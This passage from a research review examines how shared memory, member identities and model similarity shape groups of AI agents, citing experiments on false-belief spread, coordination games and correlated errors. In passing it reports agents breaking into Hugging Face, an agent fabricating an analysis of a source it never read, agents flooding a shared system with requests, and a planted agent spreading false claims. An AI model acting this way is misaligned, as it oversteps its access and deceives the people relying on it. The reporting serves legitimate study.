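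The evidence supports the slightly narrower conclusion that OpenClaw does not save social content automatically. An agent can still choose to save it. The researchers inspected only one agent's files, so they could not tell how often agents do this.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked at whether agents' behaviour changed, using 290,251 posts from the site's launch to 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could measure how similar two posts were. They then ran three comparisons:

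- **Drift.** For every agent with at least ten posts, they compared the earlier half of its posts with the later half. Most agents changed little, the most active ones least of all, and there was no common direction to the changes.
- **Feedback.** They checked whether an agent's next batch of posts moved towards those that had earned the most votes. It did so no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.
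- **Influence.** They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. The later posts were no closer to that post than one would expect by chance.

They also looked for leaders by mapping who had commented on whom each day and ranking the agents with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents comment on it. A handful of agents stood out each day, but not consistently the same ones. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 drew any comments, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. Those recommendations disagreed with one another.

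The 45 posts are weak evidence, because 30 got no reply and perhaps few agents saw them. The feedback and influence comparisons are stronger because each has a baseline, but neither shows that missing memory is the cause. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of stable leaders and consensus to the absence of a shared social memory, but they had no version of Moltbook with such a memory for comparison. Their data also cover less than two weeks.

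Other researchers see the same site as a place where agents learn from their peers. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) analysed 28,683 posts and 138 comment threads. Two raters sorted the comments by type and found that 22 per cent validated what a post said, 18 per cent extended it, 12 per cent applied it and 7 per cent reflected on the agent's own thinking. A tutorial on a skill that an agent had built drew 74,000 comments. *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) reports that agents exchanged skills, security practices and reusable workflows, and that they "built shared knowledge" without anyone telling them to.

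These accounts mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A comment that extends an idea shows that an agent used the idea once, but not that anything lasted. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* leaves open whether the agents learn in any meaningful sense. But Li and colleagues' measures could also miss real learning, because they track only the content and style of an agent's posts. An agent that copied a backup script from a tutorial and ran it every night would have learned something useful, but its posts might not change.

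Researchers could settle the matter by examining many agents' private files. Dube and colleagues propose an experiment in which agents save what they read on the site. They predict that this would produce lasting behavioural changes traceable to particular peers.

### Workspace, curated store or private notes

The simplest way to give a group of agents a shared memory is a common workspace. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey, reports that all roles in AutoGen, ChatDev and MetaGPT, three frameworks for building teams of agents, work from the same requirements, code and interface specifications. Agents hardly need to decide what to share, because everyone can already see their work. But nothing in the workspace distinguishes findings from guesses. According to the survey, later decisions can amplify early mistakes, and outdated memories can interfere with the current task.

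A curated store adds rules about what goes in and who sees it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes one such service, MemClaw, which tracks who may read each memory, which version is current, where it came from and how it moves between agents. The rules address four failures: leaks to unauthorized agents, stale information that keeps circulating, unresolved contradictions, and entries with no traceable origin.

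Members can also keep private notes and add only some of them to the shared store. *Intrinsic Memory Agents* (2025) gives each agent its own role-specific memory. The designers expect the agents to interpret the same conversation more differently as it goes on. In the software team, the reviewer might remember a discussion about login mainly as a list of security risks, while the planner remembers the deadlines.

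Filtering memories before sharing them seems to help. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a system called ShareMem, which condenses each user's sessions into local memories, then selects what to add to a common pool. This worked better than building the pool directly from raw sessions and produced a smaller pool. In another test, a version that could only add entries built a much larger pool but did worse than one that could also replace and remove them.

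### Who decides what the group remembers

Any filter needs a rule for which memories get through. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare this choice to selective breeding. Agents produce many candidate memories, and the rule determines which ones survive to shape later behaviour. (This is selection among memories within a group, not selection of whole groups.)

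They distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | What decides whether a memory lasts | Good at selecting for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned persistence | Nothing: whatever an agent writes stays | Ease of use | False memories persist |
| Constitutional or hybrid | Automated checks against principles that people wrote | Compliance with the principles at scale | Gaps in the principles |
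| Automatic | Tests or performance metrics | Anything measurable | Agents improve the metric but not what it stands for |
| Human-ratified | A person or governance process approves each memory | Good judgement, coherence, distinct roles | Bottlenecks and the operator's biases |

Cuadros and colleagues do not rank the regimes. A team could use an automatic test to decide whether to keep a faster way of compiling code, since speed is easy to measure, but a test is less suited to deciding whether "the customer cares more about reliability than new features" should guide everyone's work from now on.

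They also recommend dividing memory into four layers. In the software team, these might be:

- **Agent-local memory:** the reviewer's own list of tricks for finding security flaws.
- **Shared institutional memory:** lessons that should bind everyone, such as never testing on real customer data.
- **Archive memory:** old design documents that members can search but need not follow.
- **Project continuity memory:** a note that one coder is halfway through the login page.

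The strictest checks apply to institutional memory because it shapes every member's behaviour. When a shared lesson turns out to be wrong, Cuadros and colleagues want the correction to supersede the old entry without erasing it, so that the group also keeps a record of its mistake. This is compatible with the ShareMem result if members load only the current version and older versions stay in the archive.

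The layers are meant to manage a trade-off. If members share too little, they repeat each other's mistakes and never learn of each other's discoveries. If they share too much, specialists drift towards being the same general assistant, false memories spread more easily, and members tend to be wrong about the same things at the same time.

The evidence for this framework is thin because it consists of records from a single running system, which in April 2026 held 12 event records and eight principles that its operator had approved. Before the rules existed, three false entries sat in an automatic memory file until an audit found them. Nobody counted the total number of entries, so the error rate is unknown. After the rules were in place, an agent still made up an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the incident and approved a new principle that agents should abstain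 rather than make things up.

Another record describes a new agent that joined the system and used the shared memory while keeping a private one. This shows that shared and private memory can coexist, but nobody measured whether the agents' roles stayed distinct. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether the system would have done worse under a different arrangement. Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a controlled comparison.

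### How false records spread

Experiments on false beliefs show more clearly what happens without a filter. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 540 invented claims, such as that the K-pop group IVE had gained a seventh member called Sohwa, on groups of six agents. Five agents in each group were honest, and one had instructions to promote the claim. The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a common set of web pages. The dishonest agent added articles to this set, as did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

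The researchers then turned these channels on and off in groups running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. After ten rounds, honest agents accepted the claims at these rates:

| What honest agents could use | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| Only the question itself | 4.1% |
| Private memory | 6.6% |
| Messages | 27.5% |
| Messages and private memory | 29.8% |
| Shared web | 85.0% |
| All three | 84.4% |

The results show that a searchable common store is a very effective way to deliver a false claim. They are weaker evidence that shared memory is far more dangerous than private memory, because agents with only private memory never saw the dishonest agent's messages or articles and so had little misinformation to remember. For the same reason, the results don't show that agents trust a shared record more than a private one with the same content.

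The honest agents also did little to convince one another through the store. Acceptance was still 83.1 per cent when they published no articles, so most of them seem to have believed the dishonest agent's articles directly. The group came to share a belief because its members read the same source, much as copies of one model give the same answer because they share the same training.

These common beliefs can last. In another test, the dishonest agent fell silent at round five, but its articles and the other agents' memories stayed in place. By round ten, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility, in both of the small models tested. Persistent memory preserves a false note as well as it preserves a useful one about payment tests. On List and Pettit's account, the false note still counts towards the group's agency, because an agent can have false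 beliefs.

When the researchers added refutations of the claim to the store, acceptance fell from 84.4 to 57.1 per cent. Sending a correction to every honest agent lowered it to 27.8 per cent, perhaps because the agents did not have to find the correction among the false articles. Telling agents from the start to think independently had much less effect, leaving acceptance at 79.7 per cent. The researchers did not try deleting the false articles, which would be the obvious remedy in a store that someone curates.

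Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. With all channels open, the average acceptance rate was 85.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 94.5 per cent for the larger Qwen3-32B. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the ten models tested, at 35.1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5's was slightly higher, at 39.9 per cent. When asked directly, each of these four models accepted fewer than 5 per cent of the claims.

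### When members become alike

Even if every record is true, sharing can make a group less useful by making its members' information redundant. Before the two agents in the arithmetic experiment exchanged their halves, neither could work out the product alone, so their information was synergistic. Afterwards each had the whole answer, and their information was redundant. That was fine for a task that required both to give the same answer, but many groups are useful because their members notice different things.

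Suppose three reviewers each independently have a 60 per cent chance of catching a given flaw. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6 per cent. If they adopt a common checklist and always catch or miss the same flaws, the chance falls to 60 per cent. The checklist would have to be much better than their individual methods to make up for this.

In *LatentMem*, Fu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when all agents receive the same memory. Their system stores full records of past tasks and uses a trained component to condense a relevant record into a short memory for each agent, based on its role. When they withheld the role descriptions, every agent got the same memory, and scores on a coding benchmark fell by 2.30 points in a simple team and 6.45 points in a more complex one.

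| | Simple team (AutoGen) | Complex team (MacNet) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.4 | 70.4 |
| Identical memory for all | about 74.5 | about 72.5 |
| Memory fitted to each role | 76.8 | 78.9 |

Identical memory was still better than none, but in the complex team it provided only about a quarter of the benefit of role-specific memory. In the simple team, ChatDev's memory design did slightly worse than no memory, averaging 52.1 across six benchmarks compared with 53.6.

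These are measures of performance, and Fu and colleagues did not test whether agents with identical memories also behaved more alike. Evidence from single models suggests that they might. *MemBubble* (2026) compared five memory systems across six models and found that memory cut the number of distinct responses by 25 per cent on average. All of a model's responses were effectively the same in about 34 per cent of cases with a memory system, compared with about 6 per cent without memory and 9.5 per cent when the model received its full history instead. The narrowing may therefore come from how the memory systems select and condense the past. If several agents in a group loaded the same condensed memory, their answers would probably cluster too, but *MemBubble* did not test groups.

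Members can also remember who knows what without all knowing it themselves. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six agents that answered questions and could consult one another. The system saved information about which peers were worth consulting and reused it when the same agents met again. With two of the models, agents that started with this memory consulted peers with relevant evidence more often. The effect on the accuracy of their final answers was too uncertain to show a benefit. Still, this kind of memory makes members depend more on one another while leaving their knowledge different.

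The effect of shared memory therefore depends on which sense of acting as one is meant. Shared memory makes a group more continuous and gives its members more beliefs in common, and both are reasons to count the group as an agent. It can also increase integration by letting members use what others have found, but if every member loads the whole memory, they may come to merely agree with each other instead of complementing each other. In the software team, the builder would do well to share the list of known bugs and the plan for the next release, and to let the reviewer keep its own ways of looking for flaws.

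## Stable identities for the members

A reviewer that keeps its own notes for months has part of a stable identity. A builder can keep a member recognisably the same in four ways, and a system can use any of them without the others:

- A name that others can address. The planner can send work to "Reviewer 2" even if a different agent answers to that name each morning.
- A fixed role or persona. A member's instructions might describe it as a cautious security specialist, whether or not its colleagues know this.
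- Private memory. A member can build on its own earlier work even if its messages reach colleagues without a name.
- A credential that proves authorship. If a member signs its work with a secret cryptographic key, anyone can check that the work came from a holder of that key. The signature doesn't show that the holder still runs on the same model or remembers anything.

Stable identities can lead members to depend on one another, which should raise the group's integration. If the same reviewer will be there next week, the planner can send it every security question, and the reviewer can build up experience with them. If a coder promises to finish the payment module by Friday, a colleague can start work that relies on the module, because the same coder will be there on Friday to keep the promise or lose the colleague's trust.

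The same identities also keep members distinct. If the reviewer votes against a release, the objection stays on record as the reviewer's. In Arbel and colleagues' story of the household assistant, an investigator could use signed records to find which copy used the contractor's network and deal with that copy alone. Members who openly disagree remain distinct rather than interchangeable, but according to List, their group can still be an agent.

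### Riedl's number game

Riedl's guessing game tests how personas affect a group. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. Agents can use only their own past guesses and the "too high" or "too low" feedback. They cannot communicate and don't know how many others are playing.

In preliminary runs, Riedl varied the size of the group from 3 to 15 and tried 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Testing 50 groups per combination produced 7,150 games, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each added member cut the odds of success by about 8 per cent. At that rate, if a group of three had a 90 per cent chance of success, a group of fifteen would have about 77 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about half, perhaps because randomness stops identical agents from all making the same moves.

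The main runs used ten GPT-4.1 agents at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain. Agents got the rules and some advice to guess the midpoint of the range that remained.
- Persona. The same instructions followed a short description of a character, such as Andrej, a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin who mentors refugee youth. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 of these, and each group got a random ten.
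- Persona and a prompt about others. Agents also had to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guesses to complement them. Riedl calls this the "theory of mind" condition.

In one group given the prompt about others, an agent chose 6 in the third round, reasoning that some players might choose 4 or 5 and others 7 or 8. Another agent that received the same feedback chose 8.

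Riedl tested whether members differed by fitting three statistical models to each group's guesses. The simplest included only changes shared by the whole group. The second added a separate usual level for each agent, and the third also added a separate trend for each agent. A group counted as differentiated if either addition improved the fit by more than chance would explain.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Persona and prompt about others |
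|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | Least | More | Most |
| Synergy score above zero? | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three members' guesses help predict the group's next error? | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) |
| Success | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

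A p-value is the chance of seeing evidence at least this strong if there were no effect, so it doesn't measure how large the effect is. The synergy was small. With steady trends removed, the typical group scored 0.073 bits more than scrambled versions of its own record, and a quarter of the groups scored at least 0.04 bits less than theirs.

Members differed most in the groups given the prompt about others, but those groups had the weakest evidence of synergy on both measures. The plain groups had the least differentiation and the strongest evidence of a positive synergy score.

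The prompt about others did produce alignment. Only in this condition did three members' current guesses help to predict the group's next error, and even then, adding a third member to the best pair barely improved the prediction. The members were mostly aligning with the feedback they all received, so their guesses were largely redundant. Riedl nevertheless describes these groups as integrated, goal-directed units with complementary roles. The best support for this description is that only these groups passed the three-level check against simulated players (p = 0.025), but they clearly failed the version that removed steady trends (p = 0.991).

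Riedl also looked at whether synergy helped groups win. Neither synergy nor redundancy, measured over the first ten rounds, predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl and Rosas take this to mean that a group needs both a common goal and complementary roles. A further analysis suggested that the prompt about others helped groups indirectly by increasing their synergy, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053). Since the prompt did not significantly change overall success, any benefit was probably small or offset by some harm.

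Neither the choice of personas nor how much they differed within a group had a detectable effect. Riedl concludes that having personas at all is what matters, because they give otherwise identical agents something to build their differences on. If so, a bare label such as "player 7" might work as well as a biography, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't test the prompt about others without personas, so it can't show whether that prompt needs personas to work.

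### Results for other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition:

| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and prompt | Differentiated: plain | Differentiated: persona | Differentiated: persona and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68% | 77% | 86% |
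| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 77% | 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89% | 94% | 97% |

Personas look better in these results than in those for GPT-4.1. All four models had higher success with personas. A gap like Qwen3's 20 points would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size, though gaps of 3 or 6 points easily could. For Gemini and Qwen3, the evidence for a positive synergy score was also stronger with personas than without. Using the prompt about others as well as personas lowered success in three of the four models.

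Members can differ without complementing one another, as they did in groups of the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B. In every condition, at least 80 per cent of these groups were differentiated, but the great majority failed, usually because they kept overshooting the target in one direction and then the other.

Qwen3 agents had a different problem. An agent told that 8 was too low and then that 9 was too high could reason in circles, because no whole number lies between them. It often recognised that the other players might have changed their guesses, but still could not settle on a guess. Riedl worked around this by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering more than once. This instruction makes the Qwen3 results harder to compare with the others, since holding a guess steady can itself help a group coordinate.

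### Roles that people find for themselves

Human players often keep their guesses steady without being told to. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and language models on the same game, in groups of 2 to 17. When players also learned how far off the total was, 19 per cent of people in the largest groups kept the same guess for an entire game, so the others had fewer changing guesses to adjust to. No model did this in any condition. The models also tended to overcorrect, changing their total by about 1.4 times the error on average, compared with about 0.8 times for people.

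The models could see their own guesses from every earlier round and game, but this private memory was not enough to give them steady roles. Some people settled into a role without being assigned a persona. Human groups also got faster over successive games, while most groups of models did not. Maini and colleagues then trained a small model by rewarding it for repeating its guess when it gave a coherent reason based on group coordination, and it learned to repeat its guess more often. Builders may therefore be able to train some of this steadiness into a model instead of supplying it through a persona.

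This is the closest thing to a replication of Riedl's work, but it did not test personas, and it used models from 2024 and 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the three conditions on models released in 2026. A newer model might find complementary roles without a persona, or overthink the problem as Qwen3 did.

Riedl's game also tests only a narrow kind of identity. A persona is a description in an agent's prompt that the other players never see. Each agent has a private history in all three conditions. The agents have no names that others can use, so they can't earn reputations or make promises. As Abrahamsson and colleagues point out, the agents also learn from their instructions that a group exists and that they should help it. The game therefore provides some evidence about specialisation, but none about commitment or trust.

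### Hiding who said what

Experiments on debates between models are more relevant to these questions because the agents can see one another's answers. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five agents answer a question, then showed each agent one other agent's answer and let it revise its own. The standard prompt labelled one answer as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymous version showed the same two answers in random order, without labels.

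When two agents disagreed, the labels strongly affected whether they switched answers. On medical questions with labels, agents running on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 switched to the other agent's answer 80 per cent of the time and kept their own 19 per cent. Without labels, the figures were 51 and 49 per cent. Across five models and four benchmarks, labels shifted agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 cases.

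Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent starts with some belief in each answer, then adds a weight that depends on who gave it. Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. If it adds 1 unit for itself and 4 for the peer, the totals are 4 and 6, so it follows the peer 60 per cent of the time even though it initially favoured its own answer. If the agent can't tell which answer is its own, it has to give both the same weight. If that weight is 2.5 units, the totals are 5.5 and 4.5, and it follows the peer 45 per cent of the time.

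In this setting, an agent that knew which answer was its own was more likely to abandon it for another agent's, and the effect grew in a second round of debate. Much of this deference was harmful. With the same model and questions, hiding the identity labels cut the rate of switching from a correct answer to a wrong one by 64.3 per cent, but cut the rate of switching from a wrong answer to a correct one by only 14.9 per cent.

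Personas made agents somewhat less deferential. When Choi and colleagues gave the five agents different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, the effect of the labels fell by about a third in the 32-billion-parameter model and by less than a tenth in a smaller one. Agents adopted the doctor's answers less often than a general assistant's, even though the questions were medical. However, the standard prompt presented a peer's answer only as another agent's opinion, so the agents probably did not know which peer was the doctor.

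Telling agents which model a colleague runs on seems to matter much less than telling them which answer is their own. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) studies a system in which three advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, score political statements. If the scores differ enough, the advocates see one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own. Dietrich measured how far each advocate's score moved towards the average of its colleagues' scores, with model names visible or hidden.

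Advocates moved a good deal whether or not names were visible. Visible names increased the movement by 0.030 to 0.087 points on a scale from −2 to 2 when all three advocates ran on the same model, and reduced it by 0.031 when each ran on a different model. None of these differences was statistically significant. Dietrich still treats the change from an increase to a reduction as the central finding, but two runs of the visible-names condition with identical settings differed by as much as 0.062. Dietrich suggests that fixed roles may also have limited the effect of names, because an advocate had to stay critical or charitable whoever it was answering.

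### Names for groups and labels of trust

A label can also mark a member as belonging to a group, which encourages agreement within it. For example, agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 called themselves "the swarm". *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested such labels on 12 open models. A model answered a question after seeing seven peers give the same wrong answer, with each peer labeled as a member of the model's own group or of another one. The researchers counted how often the model switched from the answer it gave when alone to the peers' wrong answer.

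| The seven peers | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Different group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Even meaningless labels had an effect. When the groups differed only in being called "Group Blue" and "Group Green", models that answered directly followed their own group 16.4 per cent of the time and the other group 4.2 per cent. Most of the effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, which suggests that it would be weaker in agents that think at length before they act.

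Soffer and colleagues found that adding a peer from a model's own group who gave the right answer made almost no difference to how often the model followed the group's wrong answer. In classic experiments on people, by contrast, one such ally makes it much easier to resist a wrong majority. When the correct peer came from the other group, models answering directly followed their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4 per cent of the time. If the software team's reviewer is labelled as an outsider, its objection could therefore strengthen the coders' agreement.

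Claims of trustworthiness had a larger effect than group labels. When Soffer and colleagues described the seven peers as "safety-aligned", models followed them 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.2 per cent without that label. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also found that a group's apparent expertise mattered more than its structure. By contrast, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found that agents complied with a stated norm about as often when a few peers had mentioned it casually as when it came from an executive. But that experiment varied the authority behind a rule rather than the expertise of someone answering a question.

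In these experiments, a credential was only a few words in a prompt, which any agent could have copied. Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticating such identities from outside the conversation. A cryptographic signature would stop an impostor from posing as the reviewer, but it would not make the real reviewer's answers correct. Other agents might defer to a mistaken reviewer even more once they could verify who it was.

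Making members' votes public may also weaken dissent. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that conformity tended to rise in four of six models when voting was public. To avoid this while keeping members accountable, the software team could have each member submit a signed judgement before seeing anyone else's. The team could then discuss the judgements without names and keep the signatures in a log.

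Names may also make a group less willing to sacrifice a member. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a limited resource voted on proposals to remove one of them from the game. When the ballot did not name the agent, 15.0 per cent of votes approved immediate removal, compared with 9.3 per cent when it did. For delayed removal, the figures were 55.0 and 33.0 per cent. These differences were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a careful agent could work out who was at risk even without the name.

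### Do identities make a group one agent?

Differentiation between members was higher with personas than without them in all five of Riedl's models. But many groups developed differences without personas, including 89 per cent of the plain Qwen3 groups. To argue that personas make a group one agent, one would also have to show that different members complement one another and that a group of complementary members is one agent. The evidence for those two steps is weaker.

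Differences alone do not make members complementary. If ten agents each always guessed their own fixed number, they would pass a test for differentiation, but their total would never change, whatever the feedback.

Complementary members would show that the group is integrated, but not that it is an agent. Every agent in Riedl's game has instructions to help the group reach the target, so an observer can explain much of what the group does by attributing that goal to each member separately. Showing agency in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense would require a model that treats the group as a single decision-maker and predicts what it does when something changes. A researcher could change the target halfway through a game, or swap two members' personas but keep their histories in place, and compare the group's next totals with the model's predictions.

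The existing results count against modelling the group as one efficient agent. Ten guesses from 0 to 50 add up to a total between 0 and 500, and a single player who chose the total directly could find any target in that range within nine rounds by halving the range each time. Only 22 per cent of GPT-4.1's plain groups finished before round ten, compared with 25 per cent of groups with personas and 20 per cent of groups with both personas and the prompt about others. Personas therefore did little to make these groups behave like an efficient single agent. A model of a less efficient single agent might fit the results better.

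## The same model or different models

Copies of one model can act as one agent without exchanging messages, because they reason alike. Different models, to the extent that they differ, can act as one only by interacting, but each may have information the others lack.

If the whole software team runs on one model, the two coders will probably organize their files and interpret a terse note from the planner in the same way. The reviewer will probably also miss some of the bugs that the coders missed. Using one model therefore makes it easier for the agents to behave alike, but each agent has less to add to what the others know.

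### Alike without contact

Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short fiction with no guidance on the subject, and several of them, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

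Whether this sameness makes a group look like one agent depends on the task. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents had no direct way to talk, but they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. One could probably predict those prices quite well by treating the sellers as a single firm.

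In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each flooded the system with requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. A single agent in charge of all the jobs would have had no reason to compete with itself, so here the agents' similarity made them act less like a single agent.

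Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than the ones in these experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude models. The experiments had no comparison groups with mixed models, so they don't show how much mixing models would reduce the sameness.

### What similarity costs a group that votes

Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 30 per cent of code changes, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.3³ = 2.7 per cent of the time and exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore wrong 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent if their errors always coincide.

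Real groups fall somewhere in between. Researchers usually describe the overlap by the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. But this correlation doesn't determine how well a group of three will do, as the table shows for reviewers who are each wrong 30 per cent of the time.

| How the errors overlap | Correlation between any two reviewers | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
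|---|---|---|---|
| No two reviewers ever err on the same change | −0.43 | 0% | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 0 | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| The three judge as one on two changes in seven, and independently on the rest | 0.29 | 10.5% | 24.0% |
| Exactly two reviewers share every error | 0.29 | 0% | 45.0% |
| Errors always coincide | 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Two of these groups have the same correlation, but the majority is wrong almost twice as often in one as in the other. In the worse group, voting is a good deal less reliable than asking any one reviewer. But on every question, at least one reviewer in that group is right, so a coordinator that could always identify a correct reviewer would never make a mistake.

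Chen (2026) proves a general version of this point in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* For three or more models, the correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models fail together. That rate limits how accurate a group can be when it answers by picking one of its members' answers.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Different models make the same mistakes much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent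 by chance.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture agreed on more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for developer and architecture. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared each of 130 models only with models of similar ability from other developers, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

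Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, for example, two models that both know the right answer will seem to share a mistake. Harder questions could also produce more shared errors, but Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much accuracy a panel lost to shared mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel's majority agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model did so 71.8 per cent of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have agreed with the human majority about 94 per cent of the time.

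Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.391, nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. If r stayed the same, adding judges could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The benchmark includes many sentence pairs on which people disagree. If the models share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected, Kohli's method counts it as a shared error. But models' errors are also correlated on questions whose answers are less open to interpretation. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

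Copies of one model are still more alike than different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors in two answers correlated at 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and at 0.59 when they came from different models. By Kohli's formula, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers at the higher correlation and 1.65 at the lower one.

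Other researchers have compared models from the same family, such as two sizes of Qwen, with models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge whether claims were true.

| Source | Task | Error correlation within a family | Error correlation across families |
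|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | Checking product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging true and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen | A mixture of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Switching to another family lowers the correlation every time, but sometimes only slightly.

Lowering the correlation between reviewers' errors may also do little to catch more faulty changes. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20 per cent of faulty changes. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. A correlation of r adds 0.16 × r, so both accept 9.8 per cent at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2 per cent at 0.26. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but each reviewer accepted only 15 per cent of faulty changes, both would accept 6.8 per cent.

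Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9 per cent. With another type, the figures were 8.4 per cent for the same family and 8.9 per cent for different families. This evidence suggests that a reviewer's accuracy matters more than which company made it.

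Letting a model review its own work, or that of a closely related model, still risks lenient scoring. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent right against 41.

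Different models can all fail on the same questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent, while predictions based on the correlations between pairs of models gave only about 2 per cent. How often this happens seems to depend on the form of the questions. When 79 graduate-level science questions were multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, though perhaps sometimes by guessing. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 of the 79 wrong.

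### Populations of one model

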